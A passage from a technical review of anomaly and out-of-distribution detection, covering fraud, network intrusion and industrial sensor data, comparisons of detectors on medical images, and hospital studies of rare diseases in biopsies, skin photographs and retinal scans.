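A bank's labels also arrive late, because it often learns of a fraud only when the customer complains. The newest frauds are therefore still among the "normal" payments when the bank trains its detector. Label-free methods that train on unfiltered data are particularly vulnerable if a gang repeats one trick many times. When Han and colleagues copied the anomalies in their datasets up to six times, the median AUROC of label-free methods fell by 16.4%, while methods that used labels hardly changed. Repeated fraud is probably the strongest case for training on confirmed incidents, because the labels identify a pattern that has become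 too common to look unusual.

### Network attacks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detection to find intrusions, despite many years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Networks make the task harder because normal traffic varies greatly, good public data are scarce, and errors can have serious consequences. A detector may also flag traffic as unusual without showing an analyst whether it is malicious, a problem they called the semantic gap.

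Foundation models can now make good use of five labelled examples. Researchers have developed counterfactual explanations for tables and time series as well as images, which could show an analyst what would have made a connection look normal. But Yao and colleagues found that models still do worse on new kinds of anomaly. This is much the same weakness that Sommer and Paxson described, though better models have reduced it.

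Of the three datasets Ye and colleagues used, the radio recordings are the closest to this setting. They contain real measurements of mobile spectrum in normal use and during four kinds of attack, two narrowband (occupying a small part of the spectrum) and two wideband. The researchers trained on 20,000 normal recordings and 2,000 of a single attack. The table gives recall, in percent, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

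| Attack | Normal data only | With one narrowband attack labelled | With one wideband attack labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, the labelled kind | 3 | 99 | 6 |
| Narrowband, another signal | 2 | 93 | 3 |
| Wideband, signal blocked | 99 | 38 | 100 |
| Wideband, signal not blocked (the labelled kind) | 99 | 50 | 100 |

Without labels, the detector caught nearly every wideband attack but almost no narrowband ones. Labelling one narrowband attack made it good at catching narrowband attacks and poor at catching wideband ones. An operator who made that change after a narrowband incident would have opened the network to wideband attacks.

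The operator could avoid this by running both detectors and investigating anything that either one flags. On these figures, the pair would catch at least 93% of every kind of attack. The false-alarm rate would be between 5% and 10%, depending on how often both detectors flag the same normal recording. That rate is too high for a busy network, and lowering it would also lower recall. Even so, running both would let the operator add detection of new kinds of attack without losing detection of the old ones.

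Other public intrusion data have serious flaws. The KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which researchers used for many years, comes from a simulated network, and most of its records are attacks. In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. A detector could therefore score well by recognising a few very common records. On AnoShift, a 2022 benchmark built from ten years of real traffic, detectors got worse as the test data moved further in time from the training data.

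### Machine faults and industrial control

Past incidents may be more useful to factories than to banks, because fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. If a machine tends to fail in the same few ways, its faults resemble ADBench's clustered anomalies, for which labels helped most. Sabotage is an exception because an attacker can choose a method that the plant has never recorded.

Detectors trained on known defects can still miss new kinds. Yao and colleagues showed this on photographs of metal nuts from MVTec AD, the factory-inspection dataset. They trained on defects that were far from normal, with 10% of them labelled, and half of the test anomalies were new kinds that were closer to normal. DevNet gave high scores to the known defects and scores near zero to the new ones. GANomaly, a reconstruction method, detected both but also raised many false alarms. LimiX, a general foundation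 model, detected both without that many false alarms. This was a single experiment on one product, but it suggests that a plant with a few recorded defects should try a general foundation model before a specialised detector.

Sensor data also create many chances for false alarms. A system that scores one reading every second makes 86,400 decisions a day. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would raise 4,320 false alarms daily, and even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 86.

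Researchers often test detectors for industrial control on SWaT, a set of recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for experiments. It covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. About 12% of the readings from those four days were recorded during attacks, far more than operators of a real plant would expect.

Many published results on such data also use a generous scoring rule called point adjustment, under which a detector that flags any moment of an attack is credited with detecting every moment of it. Suppose an attack lasts 1,000 seconds and a detector flags 1% of seconds at random. The chance that it flags at least one of them, and so gets full credit for the attack, is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Siwon Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match or beat published methods under this rule. A plant manager comparing detectors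 would learn more from how many separate attacks each one catches, how quickly it catches them and how many false alarms it raises per day.

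## Comparative tests on medical images

Researchers have compared dozens of detectors on shared sets of scans, slides and medical photographs. They choose one collection as the ordinary data, fit the detectors to part of it, and test them on the rest mixed with outliers. Because they can't collect examples of truly unknown diseases, they take the outliers from existing collections or generate them by computer. The detectors' measured performance depends largely on which outliers they choose.

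### Wrong images, badly taken images and unseen diseases

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, divided outliers into three use cases. The table shows the outliers they used for a model that reads frontal chest X-rays.

| Use case | Outliers |
|---|---|
| Unrelated input | Everyday photographs, handwritten digits, X-rays of hands and other bones |
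| Incorrectly prepared input | Side views, X-rays taken from front to back, children's X-rays |
| Unseen disease | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung |

They ran similar tests on side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and lymph-node slides, but the slide tests included no unseen diseases. Half of the images in each test set were outliers, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

In tests on chest X-rays and retinal images, many methods adequately detected images that were unrelated or incorrectly prepared. No method detected unseen chest diseases significantly more accurately than guessing across all the repeated trials, on either frontal or side-view X-rays. The frontal X-rays of unseen diseases came from the same collection as the ordinary images, so a detector could not succeed merely by recognising another hospital's equipment.

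This failure is more serious because, in each trial, the researchers gave every detector labelled outliers of some kinds before testing it on the others. They might calibrate a detector's threshold on nodules, for example, and then test it on masses, enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs. The best method on average was a plain classifier that learned to separate the known outliers from ordinary images, using features from a diagnostic network. The autoencoders needed no class labels, but they too needed outliers to set their thresholds.

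The boundaries between the use cases are debatable. Hong and colleagues list seven sources of shift in medical images: imaging method, body part, view, image quality, acquisition protocol, disease or other target, and patient group. On their list, a child's X-ray counts as a new patient group rather than a faulty image. The distinction matters because a radiographer can retake a blurred X-ray, but a correctly taken X-ray of a child needs a doctor or a different model.

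### Does filtering out irrelevant images need deep learning?

A hospital may only want to keep obviously irrelevant files out of its diagnostic software. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical-software company VUNO, tested whether this requires a neural network. The task was to separate standard colour photographs of the retina from everything else, including brain scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and other kinds of retinal image.

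One method took 39 simple measurements of each image, such as how round the visible area was and whether the corners were dark, and passed them to 100 decision trees. The other was ResNet-18, a standard neural network pretrained on ImageNet. Both learned from labelled examples of retinal photographs and outliers, so neither was label-free.

The trees and the network both reached an AUROC of 100%. At the lowest resolution, the trees classified 99.9% of 15,234 external test images correctly and the network 99.7%. These accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because 96% of the external images were outliers, so a filter that rejected every image would have scored 96%. The paper also lists two of the external collections, of skin lesions and bowel endoscopies, among its training data.

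At half resolution, the trees' accuracy fell to 98.5%, or about 230 errors, while their AUROC stayed at 100%. The scores still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

The paper recommends the trees mainly for their speed, since they took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183. However, loading the model and the image accounted for 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds. Without loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the trees took 16, so a hospital that kept the model in memory might gain no speed by using the trees. The remaining reason to use simple measurements would then be that people can see why the filter rejected an image.

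More complex detectors can fail at equally easy tasks. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave chest X-rays to a skin-lesion classifier. FeatureNorm, an earlier method that uses the strength of a network's internal responses, reached an AUROC of 90.5% with ResNet-18 but only 23.1% with the larger ResNet-50. The skin images are in colour and the X-rays are grey, so a simple colour check should have separated them.

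Chen and colleagues' own method, MECAM, hides the parts of the image that influenced the classifier and measures how much the features change. It exceeded 99% with both networks. They call it "unsupervised" because it trains without outliers, but it requires a classifier trained on class labels. They tested it only on far outliers, so the results are little evidence of how well it would detect unseen skin diseases.

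### Brain scans and the advantage of bright lesions

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) is a competition in which teams train detectors on normal scans and the organisers run them on hidden test data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes the normal data as brain MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of people over 50 whom doctors had referred for colonoscopy. The outliers include artificially altered scans and scans showing real diseases. Performance varied so much between types of anomaly that no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

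A method that ranks high in the competition may not be useful for detecting disease. The blended-patch method of Tan and colleagues won in 2020 but did much worse on real lesions in a separate CT test than on artificial anomalies.

Many other comparisons use only brain MRI. In 2021, Christoph Baur and colleagues compared several autoencoders and other reconstruction methods on the same brain scans. Cai, Zhang and colleagues point out in *MedIAnomaly* (2024) that this comparison covered only reconstruction methods and was hard to reproduce because it relied partly on private data.

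Felix Meissen and colleagues found in the same year that a much simpler method, flagging the brightest pixels, could outline tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions better than several learned models. It works on FLAIR, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid and makes these lesions appear bright.

A later result from Meissen and colleagues, which Cai and colleagues describe, helps explain why bright lesions make reconstruction methods look better than they are. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.5. An autoencoder replaces every lesion with perfectly healthy-looking tissue, but it also blurs the edges of healthy structures, which causes errors of 0.15.

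| Region | Original | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright lesion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Healthy edge | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.0225 |
| Moderately bright lesion | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The bright lesion has by far the largest error, but a threshold on the original brightness would find it too. The moderately bright lesion has a smaller error than the healthy edge, even though the autoencoder has worked exactly as intended. A benchmark of mostly bright lesions would not reveal this weakness.

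A brightness threshold also requires some prior knowledge, because someone has to know whether the disease makes the image brighter or darker. Cai and colleagues included such a threshold as a baseline and had to reverse it for one set of brain tumours, so that darker pixels counted as more abnormal.

In 2025, Cosmin Bercea and colleagues tested newer generative models, including diffusion models, on a more varied set of brain diseases. They measured how well each model had learned healthy anatomy and how well it detected disease, and found that models that had learned healthy anatomy well detected a wide range of conditions. This is a harder test than finding bright spots, because many diseases change the brain's shape more than its brightness.

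### Test sets with shortcuts

Cai and colleagues compared 30 detectors trained only on normal images, using seven datasets of chest X-rays, brain MRI, retinal photographs, skin lesions and lymph-node slides. Before choosing these datasets, they tested a plain autoencoder on two others that were already popular.

On Hyper-Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, the plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 99.5%, while published methods had scored between 81.3% and 99.6%. On OCT2017, a set of retinal scans, it reached 96.4%, compared with the 83.0% that an earlier paper had reported for an autoencoder. Some of the apparent progress on these datasets may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a poorly built baseline.

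The endoscopy images also had a shortcut. Every normal image had a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal images had a black thumbnail or none, so a detector could score well without learning anything about the bowel. In the retinal scans, the diseases distorted the tissue so obviously that almost any method could find them.

The seven datasets that replaced these two may still contain shortcuts. In one of the brain-tumour sets, the normal and abnormal images come partly from different collections, so a detector could learn differences in how they were prepared. In the other, tumours appear most often in slices from the middle of the brain, where even healthy slices look different from those near the top. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and use that dataset mainly to test how well detectors outline tumours.

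Most of the best detectors in the comparison used networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they relied indirectly on its labels. Some took the pretrained features as input, while one autoencoder used them to measure how much its reconstruction differed from the original.

Without ImageNet pretraining, reconstruction methods did better than self-supervised ones at deciding whether a whole image was abnormal. The opposite is true on natural photographs, where CSI and rotation prediction beat VAEs by a wide margin. A possible reason for the difference is that a diseased chest X-ray still shows a chest, so learning to recognize the image's orientation does little to help a detector find the disease.

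### Twenty-three methods on pathology slides

In *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 23 detectors on slides of human colon with Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the gut), diseased mouse kidneys, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. For comparison, they added photographs of hazelnuts and tiles from the factory-inspection dataset MVTec AD. All the detectors trained only on normal images, and many used pretrained networks.

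The average AUROC was 88.8% on the factory photographs and 64.5% on the real pathology slides. The table shows six of the methods, with training stopped when the loss on normal images was lowest.

| Method | Type | Factory photographs | Colon, large patches | Kidney, small patches | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | Pretrained features | 97.4 | 98.3 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| DFM | Pretrained features | 98.3 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 51.5 |
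| PatchCore | Pretrained features | 84.9 | 95.6 | 78.6 | 55.8 |
| Reverse distillation | Student–teacher | 96.8 | 96.0 | 45.9 | 55.7 |
| IGD | Reconstruction | 95.7 | 99.8 | 68.5 | 46.5 |
| GANomaly | Reconstruction | 65.6 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 12.9 |

Four of these methods scored above 95% on the colon slides and close to chance on the lymph nodes. A laboratory that chose DFM for its near-perfect results on Crohn's disease would have found it useless for detecting metastatic cancer. PANDA was the only one of the six that worked well throughout. Cui and colleagues used default settings for every dataset, which may have lowered some methods' scores. PatchCore, for example, scored 84.9% on factory photographs, far below the 99% its designers reported on the full MVTec AD dataset.

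The comparison also showed that a method described as trained only on normal data can still depend on abnormal examples. A network's performance changes as it trains, so researchers must choose when to stop. On the lymph node images, IGD reached an AUROC of 92.7% when the researchers used abnormal validation images to choose the stopping point, but only 34.8% when they trained it to the end.

The choice can be made without abnormal images. The detector saves several versions of the network during training and scores each new image with all of them. It divides each score by that version's average score on normal validation images, then keeps the highest ratio. This method also gave IGD 92.7% on the lymph nodes. Across all the pathology slides and detectors, however, it averaged 64.2%, compared with 67.9% when abnormal images guided the choice.

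Magnification also affected the results. On the colon slides, detectors averaged 76.7% with large patches and 64.0% with small ones. On the kidney slides, they did slightly better with small patches. Crohn's disease may be easier to recognise from the arrangement of the tissue, but a laboratory looking for an unknown disease can't know which magnification will reveal it.

In an artificial test, Cui and colleagues drew circles on images of healthy tissue and trained the detectors on either the densely or the sparsely covered ones. The average AUROC was 79.2% when dense images were treated as normal and 55.1% when sparse images were. FastFlow, a normalising flow, fell from 100% to about 3%, so it rated sparse images as more abnormal than dense ones even when trained only on sparse images. This version of the test had only 24 training images, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show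 that a detector's success can depend on which group is treated as normal.

### Detectors attached to a diagnostic classifier

Gutbrod and colleagues examined the other task, guarding a diagnostic model. They tested 24 detectors that work on top of an existing classifier, using 14 datasets arranged into three benchmarks:

- **Cells:** a classifier finds dividing cells in tumour slides. The near outliers are cells from other cancers, in people or dogs, usually with a different scanner or stain as well.
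- **Surgery:** a classifier names the instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. The near outliers show unfamiliar instruments, some of them in other operations.
- **Brain:** a classifier separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients on MRI scans. The near outliers are scans with strokes or tumours, and CT scans of the head.

All 24 detectors depended on class labels because the classifiers did. The researchers tuned the detectors' settings on a separate sample of near outliers. The table gives AUROCs on near outliers, in percent, except in the last column, which gives the average share of near outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images.

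| Method | Cells | Surgery | Brain | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 12.0 |
| ViM (features and confidence) | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 48.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 51.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 62.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 91.7 |

The best-performing method combines Mahalanobis distances from many network layers and uses examples of both ordinary images and outliers to learn how much weight to give each layer. Its lead over the one-layer version therefore comes from the extra information in those examples as well as from a better design.

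The detector's success also seems to come largely from detecting changes in equipment. On the cell images, it separated the same kind of tumour on a different scanner from the ordinary data with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 91.8% for different tumours. It did much worse on a tumour type from the same scanner and institution as the ordinary data. A laboratory using it could get an alarm for almost every slide from a new scanner and still miss an unfamiliar cancer on slides from its usual scanner.

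It is also unclear how much the high scores on brain scans reflect disease, because the scans with strokes and tumours came from other datasets. ViM reached 98.4% on near outliers, but it also reached 98.8% on healthy people and Alzheimer's patients whose scans came from a different scanner or type of MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that flagging a new scanner can itself be useful in medicine, where classifiers often have too little training data to handle its scans. That argument applies when a detector is used to guard a classifier against unfamiliar scans, but not when it is meant to find disease.

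Softmax confidence failed because the surgery classifier was more confident about some unfamiliar images than about ordinary ones, which is a well-known problem. When it labelled ordinary images as showing a grasper, its average confidence was 79%. When it gave the same label to images of robotic surgery on pigs, its average confidence was 94%, because the unfamiliar instruments had features close to those of graspers.

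Far outliers were sometimes harder to detect than near ones. ViM's AUROC on the surgery benchmark was 81.1% for near outliers but 55.3% for far outliers, which were images of bowel polyps and eye operations. The classifier predicted with very high confidence that the polyp images contained no surgical instrument. That answer may often have been correct, even though the images were completely unsuitable for the classifier.

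### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Medical images often contain things that are neither disease nor healthy tissue, such as a surgeon's ink marks on the skin. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that how well these artefacts are detected depends on how closely they resemble the part of the image that a classifier uses. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

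The researchers trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using only images without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on images with ink or colour charts, sorted by the colour of the ink or chart. Skin lesions are reddish brown, so they counted red ink as similar to a lesion and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

Most methods detected red ink better than black ink, even though black ink looks less like anything in the training data. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Across the ink and colour-chart tests, methods that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the artefact's colour was dissimilar to the training data, compared with 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the classifier's confidence.

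Images with red artefacts might differ from those with black artefacts in ways other than colour, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better when the chart was similar in colour to a lesion.

Another experiment changed the classifier's target instead. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The heart is normally bright, and Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% in AUROC. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.3%. This is good evidence that the classifier's target causes the effect, at least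 for Mahalanobis distance.

The likely explanation is that Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which ordinary features vary widely. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in artefact colour tended to fall along these directions (correlation 0.47), so even a large change in colour may add little to the anomaly score.

Missing an artefact can affect the diagnosis. Classification accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink, and 9 points lower with black ink. A hospital that tested its detector only with red marks could overestimate how well it catches the purple and black marks that reduce accuracy.

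Randomly changing the colours of training images reduced the gap for some methods but widened it for others, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features worked better. The researchers identified these directions using colour charts, and the correction also worked on ink, but the method still requires examples of artefacts in different colours.

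Five of the 40 detectors did not depend on the lesion classifier. Two of them, Deep SVDD and a detector trained on blended patches, also did worse on dissimilar colours. A diffusion model that measured reconstruction error was the only method in the comparison whose AUROC did not fall in any of the three skin-image tests. The reported results use the best setting for each method, so a hospital that had to choose its settings without outliers might get worse results.

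### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

Differences in the information available to the detectors make their scores hard to compare across studies.

| Comparison | Class labels on ordinary data? | Outliers in training or tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Only for methods based on a classifier | Yes, for every method |
| *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | No | Yes, both methods trained on them |
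| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Not in training MECAM |
| MOOD challenge | No | The 2020 winner made its own from normal scans |
| Cai and colleagues | No | Some methods made their own |
| Cui and colleagues | No | Some made their own; one stopping rule used real anomalies |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for tuning; the winner also learned its weights from them |
| Anthony and colleagues | For 35 of 40 methods | Two trained on everyday photographs |

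The most consistent finding is that good features matter more than elaborate reconstruction. When abnormal images were used to choose the stopping point, Cui and colleagues found that methods modeling pretrained features averaged 69.2%, compared with 56.4% for reconstruction methods. Cai and colleagues also found that pretrained networks did well, and Gutbrod and colleagues found that feature-based methods beat confidence-based ones. A hospital starting without abnormal examples therefore has reason to try a pretrained feature detector before training a generative model from scratch.

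Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to choosing a method for medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues found that confidence-based methods did better than feature-based ones on ImageNet, the reverse of their medical results. They suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may keep the features of in-distribution images closer together, but they did not test this explanation. Cao and colleagues had also ranked methods in almost the opposite order from an earlier comparison on natural images, even though the two studies shared code for some methods.

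The ranking of methods can reverse even within one medical dataset, so a clinic that expects more than one kind of artefact can't rely on a single ranking. In the skin-lesion results of Anthony and colleagues, feature-based methods averaged about 80% on colour charts of dissimilar colours, compared with about 60% for confidence-based methods. On ink of dissimilar colours, confidence-based methods did better, averaging about 71% compared with about 63%.

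Constructed test sets also give little idea of how many of a detector's alarms would be useful in a clinic. In the datasets of Cai and colleagues, between 40% and 70% of the test images are abnormal, whereas 0.64% of the Cambridge biopsies showed dysplasia or cancer. At that lower rate, a far larger share of the alarms would be false.

A test set can contain many images but few patients. The colon test contained 1,280 small abnormal patches from at most 16 people with Crohn's disease. The surgery benchmark took all its ordinary images from six operations at a single hospital. A detector might learn the peculiarities of those patients or that operating theatre, and testing it on thousands more images from the same sources would not reveal the mistake.

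## Studies on hospital and laboratory records

A hospital's archive holds cases from thousands of patients, with their doctors' diagnoses. Researchers can train a detector on the ordinary cases and check whether it flags the unusual ones. Such studies are closer to clinical work than tests on public image collections, although someone still has to choose which cases to include.

### Rare findings in stomach and colon biopsies

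In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel and colleagues tried to detect every uncommon disease of the stomach and colon with one method. Earlier work on tissue slides had mostly treated a single disease as the anomaly, such as breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Dippel and colleagues treated the ten findings that made up about 90% of cases as normal: healthy tissue from each organ, five forms of stomach inflammation and three common growths of the colon. They treated the 56 rarer diseases as anomalies.

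The study used 5,423 slides, but fewer than half show the stomach or colon biopsies it was about.

| Slides | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Common findings, Charité hospital, Berlin | 1,973 | Training and testing |
| Rare findings, Charité | 200 | Testing only |
| Other organs, Charité | 2,901 | Stand-in outliers |
| Common and rare findings, LMU university hospital, Munich | 349 | Testing only |

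The researchers got only 126 of the 200 rare slides from two years of routine work in Berlin, and took the other 74 from archives going back to 2000. The stomach and colon had 100 rare slides each. The number of slides per diagnosis ranged from 23 for ordinary colon cancer to one for a worm infection of the stomach.

They compared two kinds of detector. Both cut a slide into small patches, score every patch and average the highest-scoring 10%.

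- **Nearest neighbours.** A network called CTransPath turns each patch into features, and the score depends on the distance to the most similar patches from common findings. CTransPath had learned without labels from 32,220 slides covering 32 cancer subtypes. In a second version, the researchers also fine-tuned it on common findings with a one-class loss.
- **Outlier exposure.** A classifier learns to separate common findings from tissue of other organs, and the score is the probability it gives to "other organ". Half of the outlier patches came from nearby parts of the gut, so the stomach detector trained against normal colon, for example. The rest came from organs such as the kidney and prostate. Muscle and connective tissue look much the same everywhere, so the researchers removed outlier patches that closely resembled the common findings.

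The table gives AUROCs, in percent, with the better self-supervised version in the first row.

| Method | Stomach slides | Colon slides | Stomach patches | Colon patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised features | 94.95 | 89.76 | 89.73 | 87.03 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.04 | 91.01 | 91.37 | 90.47 |

Both methods ranked most of the rare findings well above the common ones and did best on cancers. These results are much stronger evidence than a test on one disease would be, because the anomalies included lymphomas, sarcomas, melanomas and other tumours that look quite different from each other.

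### How little the outliers added

On stomach slides, outlier exposure raised AUROC by 0.09 points. With 961 common and 100 rare slides, that equals ranking about 86 more of the 96,100 possible common-rare pairs correctly. By a standard formula, the sampling error of an AUROC with so few rare slides is about 1.5 points for the stomach and 2 for the colon. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both methods scored the same slides, but the stomach result is effectively a tie and the colon result a modest lead at best. The gains were larger on patches, at 1.6 and 3.4 points, so outliers may help more with showing a pathologist where to look than with deciding which slides to open.

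The outliers were also unusually good because they came from the same laboratory as the gut biopsies and had the same kind of stain, which made it harder for a network to succeed by recognising another hospital's colours. A university pathology department examines tissue from every organ, so it receives slides of kidney, liver and breast every day with the organ already recorded, a supply of labelled outliers that few other branches of medicine have.

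Some of the stand-ins may have resembled the real anomalies. The 2,901 slides included diseased tissue, and 204 of them came from the breast. The rare stomach findings included five breast cancers that had spread to the stomach. If the breast slides showed similar cancers, the detector was trained on tissue close to some of the anomalies it was later tested on.

The nearest-neighbour method also used outside tissue, through the slides on which CTransPath was pretrained. Those slides probably included stomach and colon cancers, so the method may well have learned from anomalies even though it had no labels. Outlier exposure did not depend on this pretraining, since a small network trained from scratch performed about as well as a fine-tuned CTransPath. A laboratory can therefore either download a pretrained network or collect a few thousand slides from other organs, but based on these results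 it has little reason to collect the slides if a pretrained network is available.

Neither method needed a large archive of gut biopsies. About 100 slides of common findings were enough to describe what was normal.

### Cases cleared and conditions missed

A detector saves time only if it can safely clear some slides. The researchers set the threshold to catch a chosen share of the Berlin hospital's rare findings and counted the cases below it as cleared. The table gives the percentage cleared.

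| Rare findings caught | Stomach | Colon | Colon, leaving out two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2 | 4.21 | 22.29 |
| 99% | 51.91 | 4.99 | 49.46 |
| 95% | 72.93 | 38.2 | 85.22 |

The two conditions in the last column account for six of the 100 rare colon slides. They are pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria along the surface and that pathologists usually need a special stain to see. Excluding these conditions is reasonable when comparing the detector with a pathologist, but a hospital using the detector cannot exclude a subtle disease it has not yet seen.

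The detector also had difficulty with collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two treatable causes of chronic diarrhoea. Dippel and colleagues note that some changes in the structure of the colon are hard to see on a single patch, even for pathologists, and suggest using larger patches as well. Averaging the top 10% of patches may also hide a lesion that covers far fewer patches.

In LMU Munich's announcement *AI in medicine* (2024), the pathologist Frederick Klauschen says that AI could automatically diagnose "around a quarter to a third of cases". That fits the stomach results, but it is roughly right for the colon only if the two difficult conditions are excluded. If they are included, the figure is about one in 24. A second model or a pathologist would still have to identify which common finding each cleared slide shows, because these findings include bacterial gastritis and precancerous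 growths.

The researchers could find these thresholds only because they knew which slides were rare. Even a detector that catches all 100 rare slides could miss about 3% of future rare findings.

At the 95% setting, the stomach detector would also raise many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 biopsies had rare findings, it would flag 95 of them and about 244 of the other 900, assuming that the cleared percentage applies to the common findings. Roughly 28% of flags would be correct, well above the one in nine calculated earlier for dysplasia or cancer at Addenbrooke's, mainly because "rare" here covers a tenth of all cases.

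### The second hospital

Without retraining, the outlier-exposure detector reached 94.5% on stomach slides and 85.88% on colon slides from a Munich laboratory that used a different scanner. The researchers found that randomly varying the colours in training and standardising the stain were critical to these results.

They made the Munich test somewhat easier by leaving out slides with tearing unlike anything seen in Berlin, and they matched the severity of colon inflammation to the Berlin cases. The test was harder in another respect, because 12 of the 94 rare colon slides showed collagenous colitis, compared with 4 of 100 in Berlin. The five-point drop on colon may therefore reflect the mix of diseases as much as the new scanner.

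Artefacts such as pen marks and blur had less effect than real disease, but on slides with rare findings, artefact patches still reached AUROCs of 75.64% for the stomach and 80.89% for the colon. Dippel and colleagues conclude that artefacts did not have a major influence on their results. That may be true of the slide rankings, since slides with common findings also contain artefacts, but a pathologist using the detector's heatmap could still expect it to highlight some of them.

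### What labelled rare diseases added in dermatology

Roy and colleagues had taken a more expensive route a few years earlier. Their 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants had photographed patients' skin with ordinary digital cameras. They trained a classifier on 26 common conditions and divided the 199 rare ones into three groups:

- 68 conditions (1,111 cases) for training
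- 66 conditions (1,082 cases) for choosing settings
- 65 conditions (937 cases) for testing

No rare condition appeared in more than one group, so the detector could not succeed by recognizing a condition from its training data. This design may underestimate the detector's value in a clinic, where some of those conditions would appear again.

Their method gives each rare training condition a class of its own, next to the 26 common ones. The training loss is

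L = L_fine + λ · L_coarse

where L_fine penalises naming the wrong condition and L_coarse penalises confusing common conditions with rare ones. The anomaly score adds up the probabilities of all 68 rare classes. If a new disease gets 20% for each of three rare conditions, none of them is a convincing diagnosis, but the score is 60%.

In the table, FPR95 is the share of one group misclassified when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly. Accuracy is for the 26 common conditions. All figures are percentages.

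| Method | Rare conditions in training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 72.1 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 68.1 | 90.4 | 69.1 |
| Standard outlier exposure | Yes, unnamed | 72.9 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| One extra class for everything rare | Yes, unnamed | 75.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| One class per rare condition, λ = 0 | Yes, named | 78.3 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
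| Full method, λ = 0.1 | Yes, named | 79.4 | 65.9 | 74.0 |

Using real rare diseases as outlier examples helped very little when the classifier was trained only to be unsure about them. Much of the improvement came from training it to identify each disease. The labels for this required diagnoses from several board-certified dermatologists, and there were only 16 training cases per rare condition on average.

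The study used another 1,082 cases to choose settings for every method in the table, including the two that trained without outliers. The choice mattered, because raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the AUROC to 71.3% and the accuracy on common conditions to 50.5%. In total, the method used 2,193 diagnosed rare cases to gain 7.3 points, and its FPR95 was still too high for a clinic to rely on.

The gut-biopsy detectors scored far higher than the dermatology detectors without any labelled rare diseases, but their task may have been easier, so the comparison does not show that paying for labels is wasteful. Stained tissue under a microscope looks much more uniform than skin photographed at different distances and in different light. The dermatology detectors also had to separate rare conditions from 26 common ones, many of which may resemble them.

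### Retinal scans without any outliers

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) builds a three-dimensional picture of the retina from many cross-sections, called B-scans. An eye clinic's scanner produces only pictures of eyes, so it has no equivalent of the kidney and prostate slides. *Anomaly Detection in Retinal OCT Images With Deep Learning-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Aresta, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on 279 normal scans and no abnormal ones.

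The detector is a student–teacher method that runs in reverse. The teacher, a network pretrained on ImageNet, describes a B-scan at several levels of detail. A third network squeezes these descriptions into a short summary, and the student tries to rebuild the teacher's features from the summary. At each position, the error is

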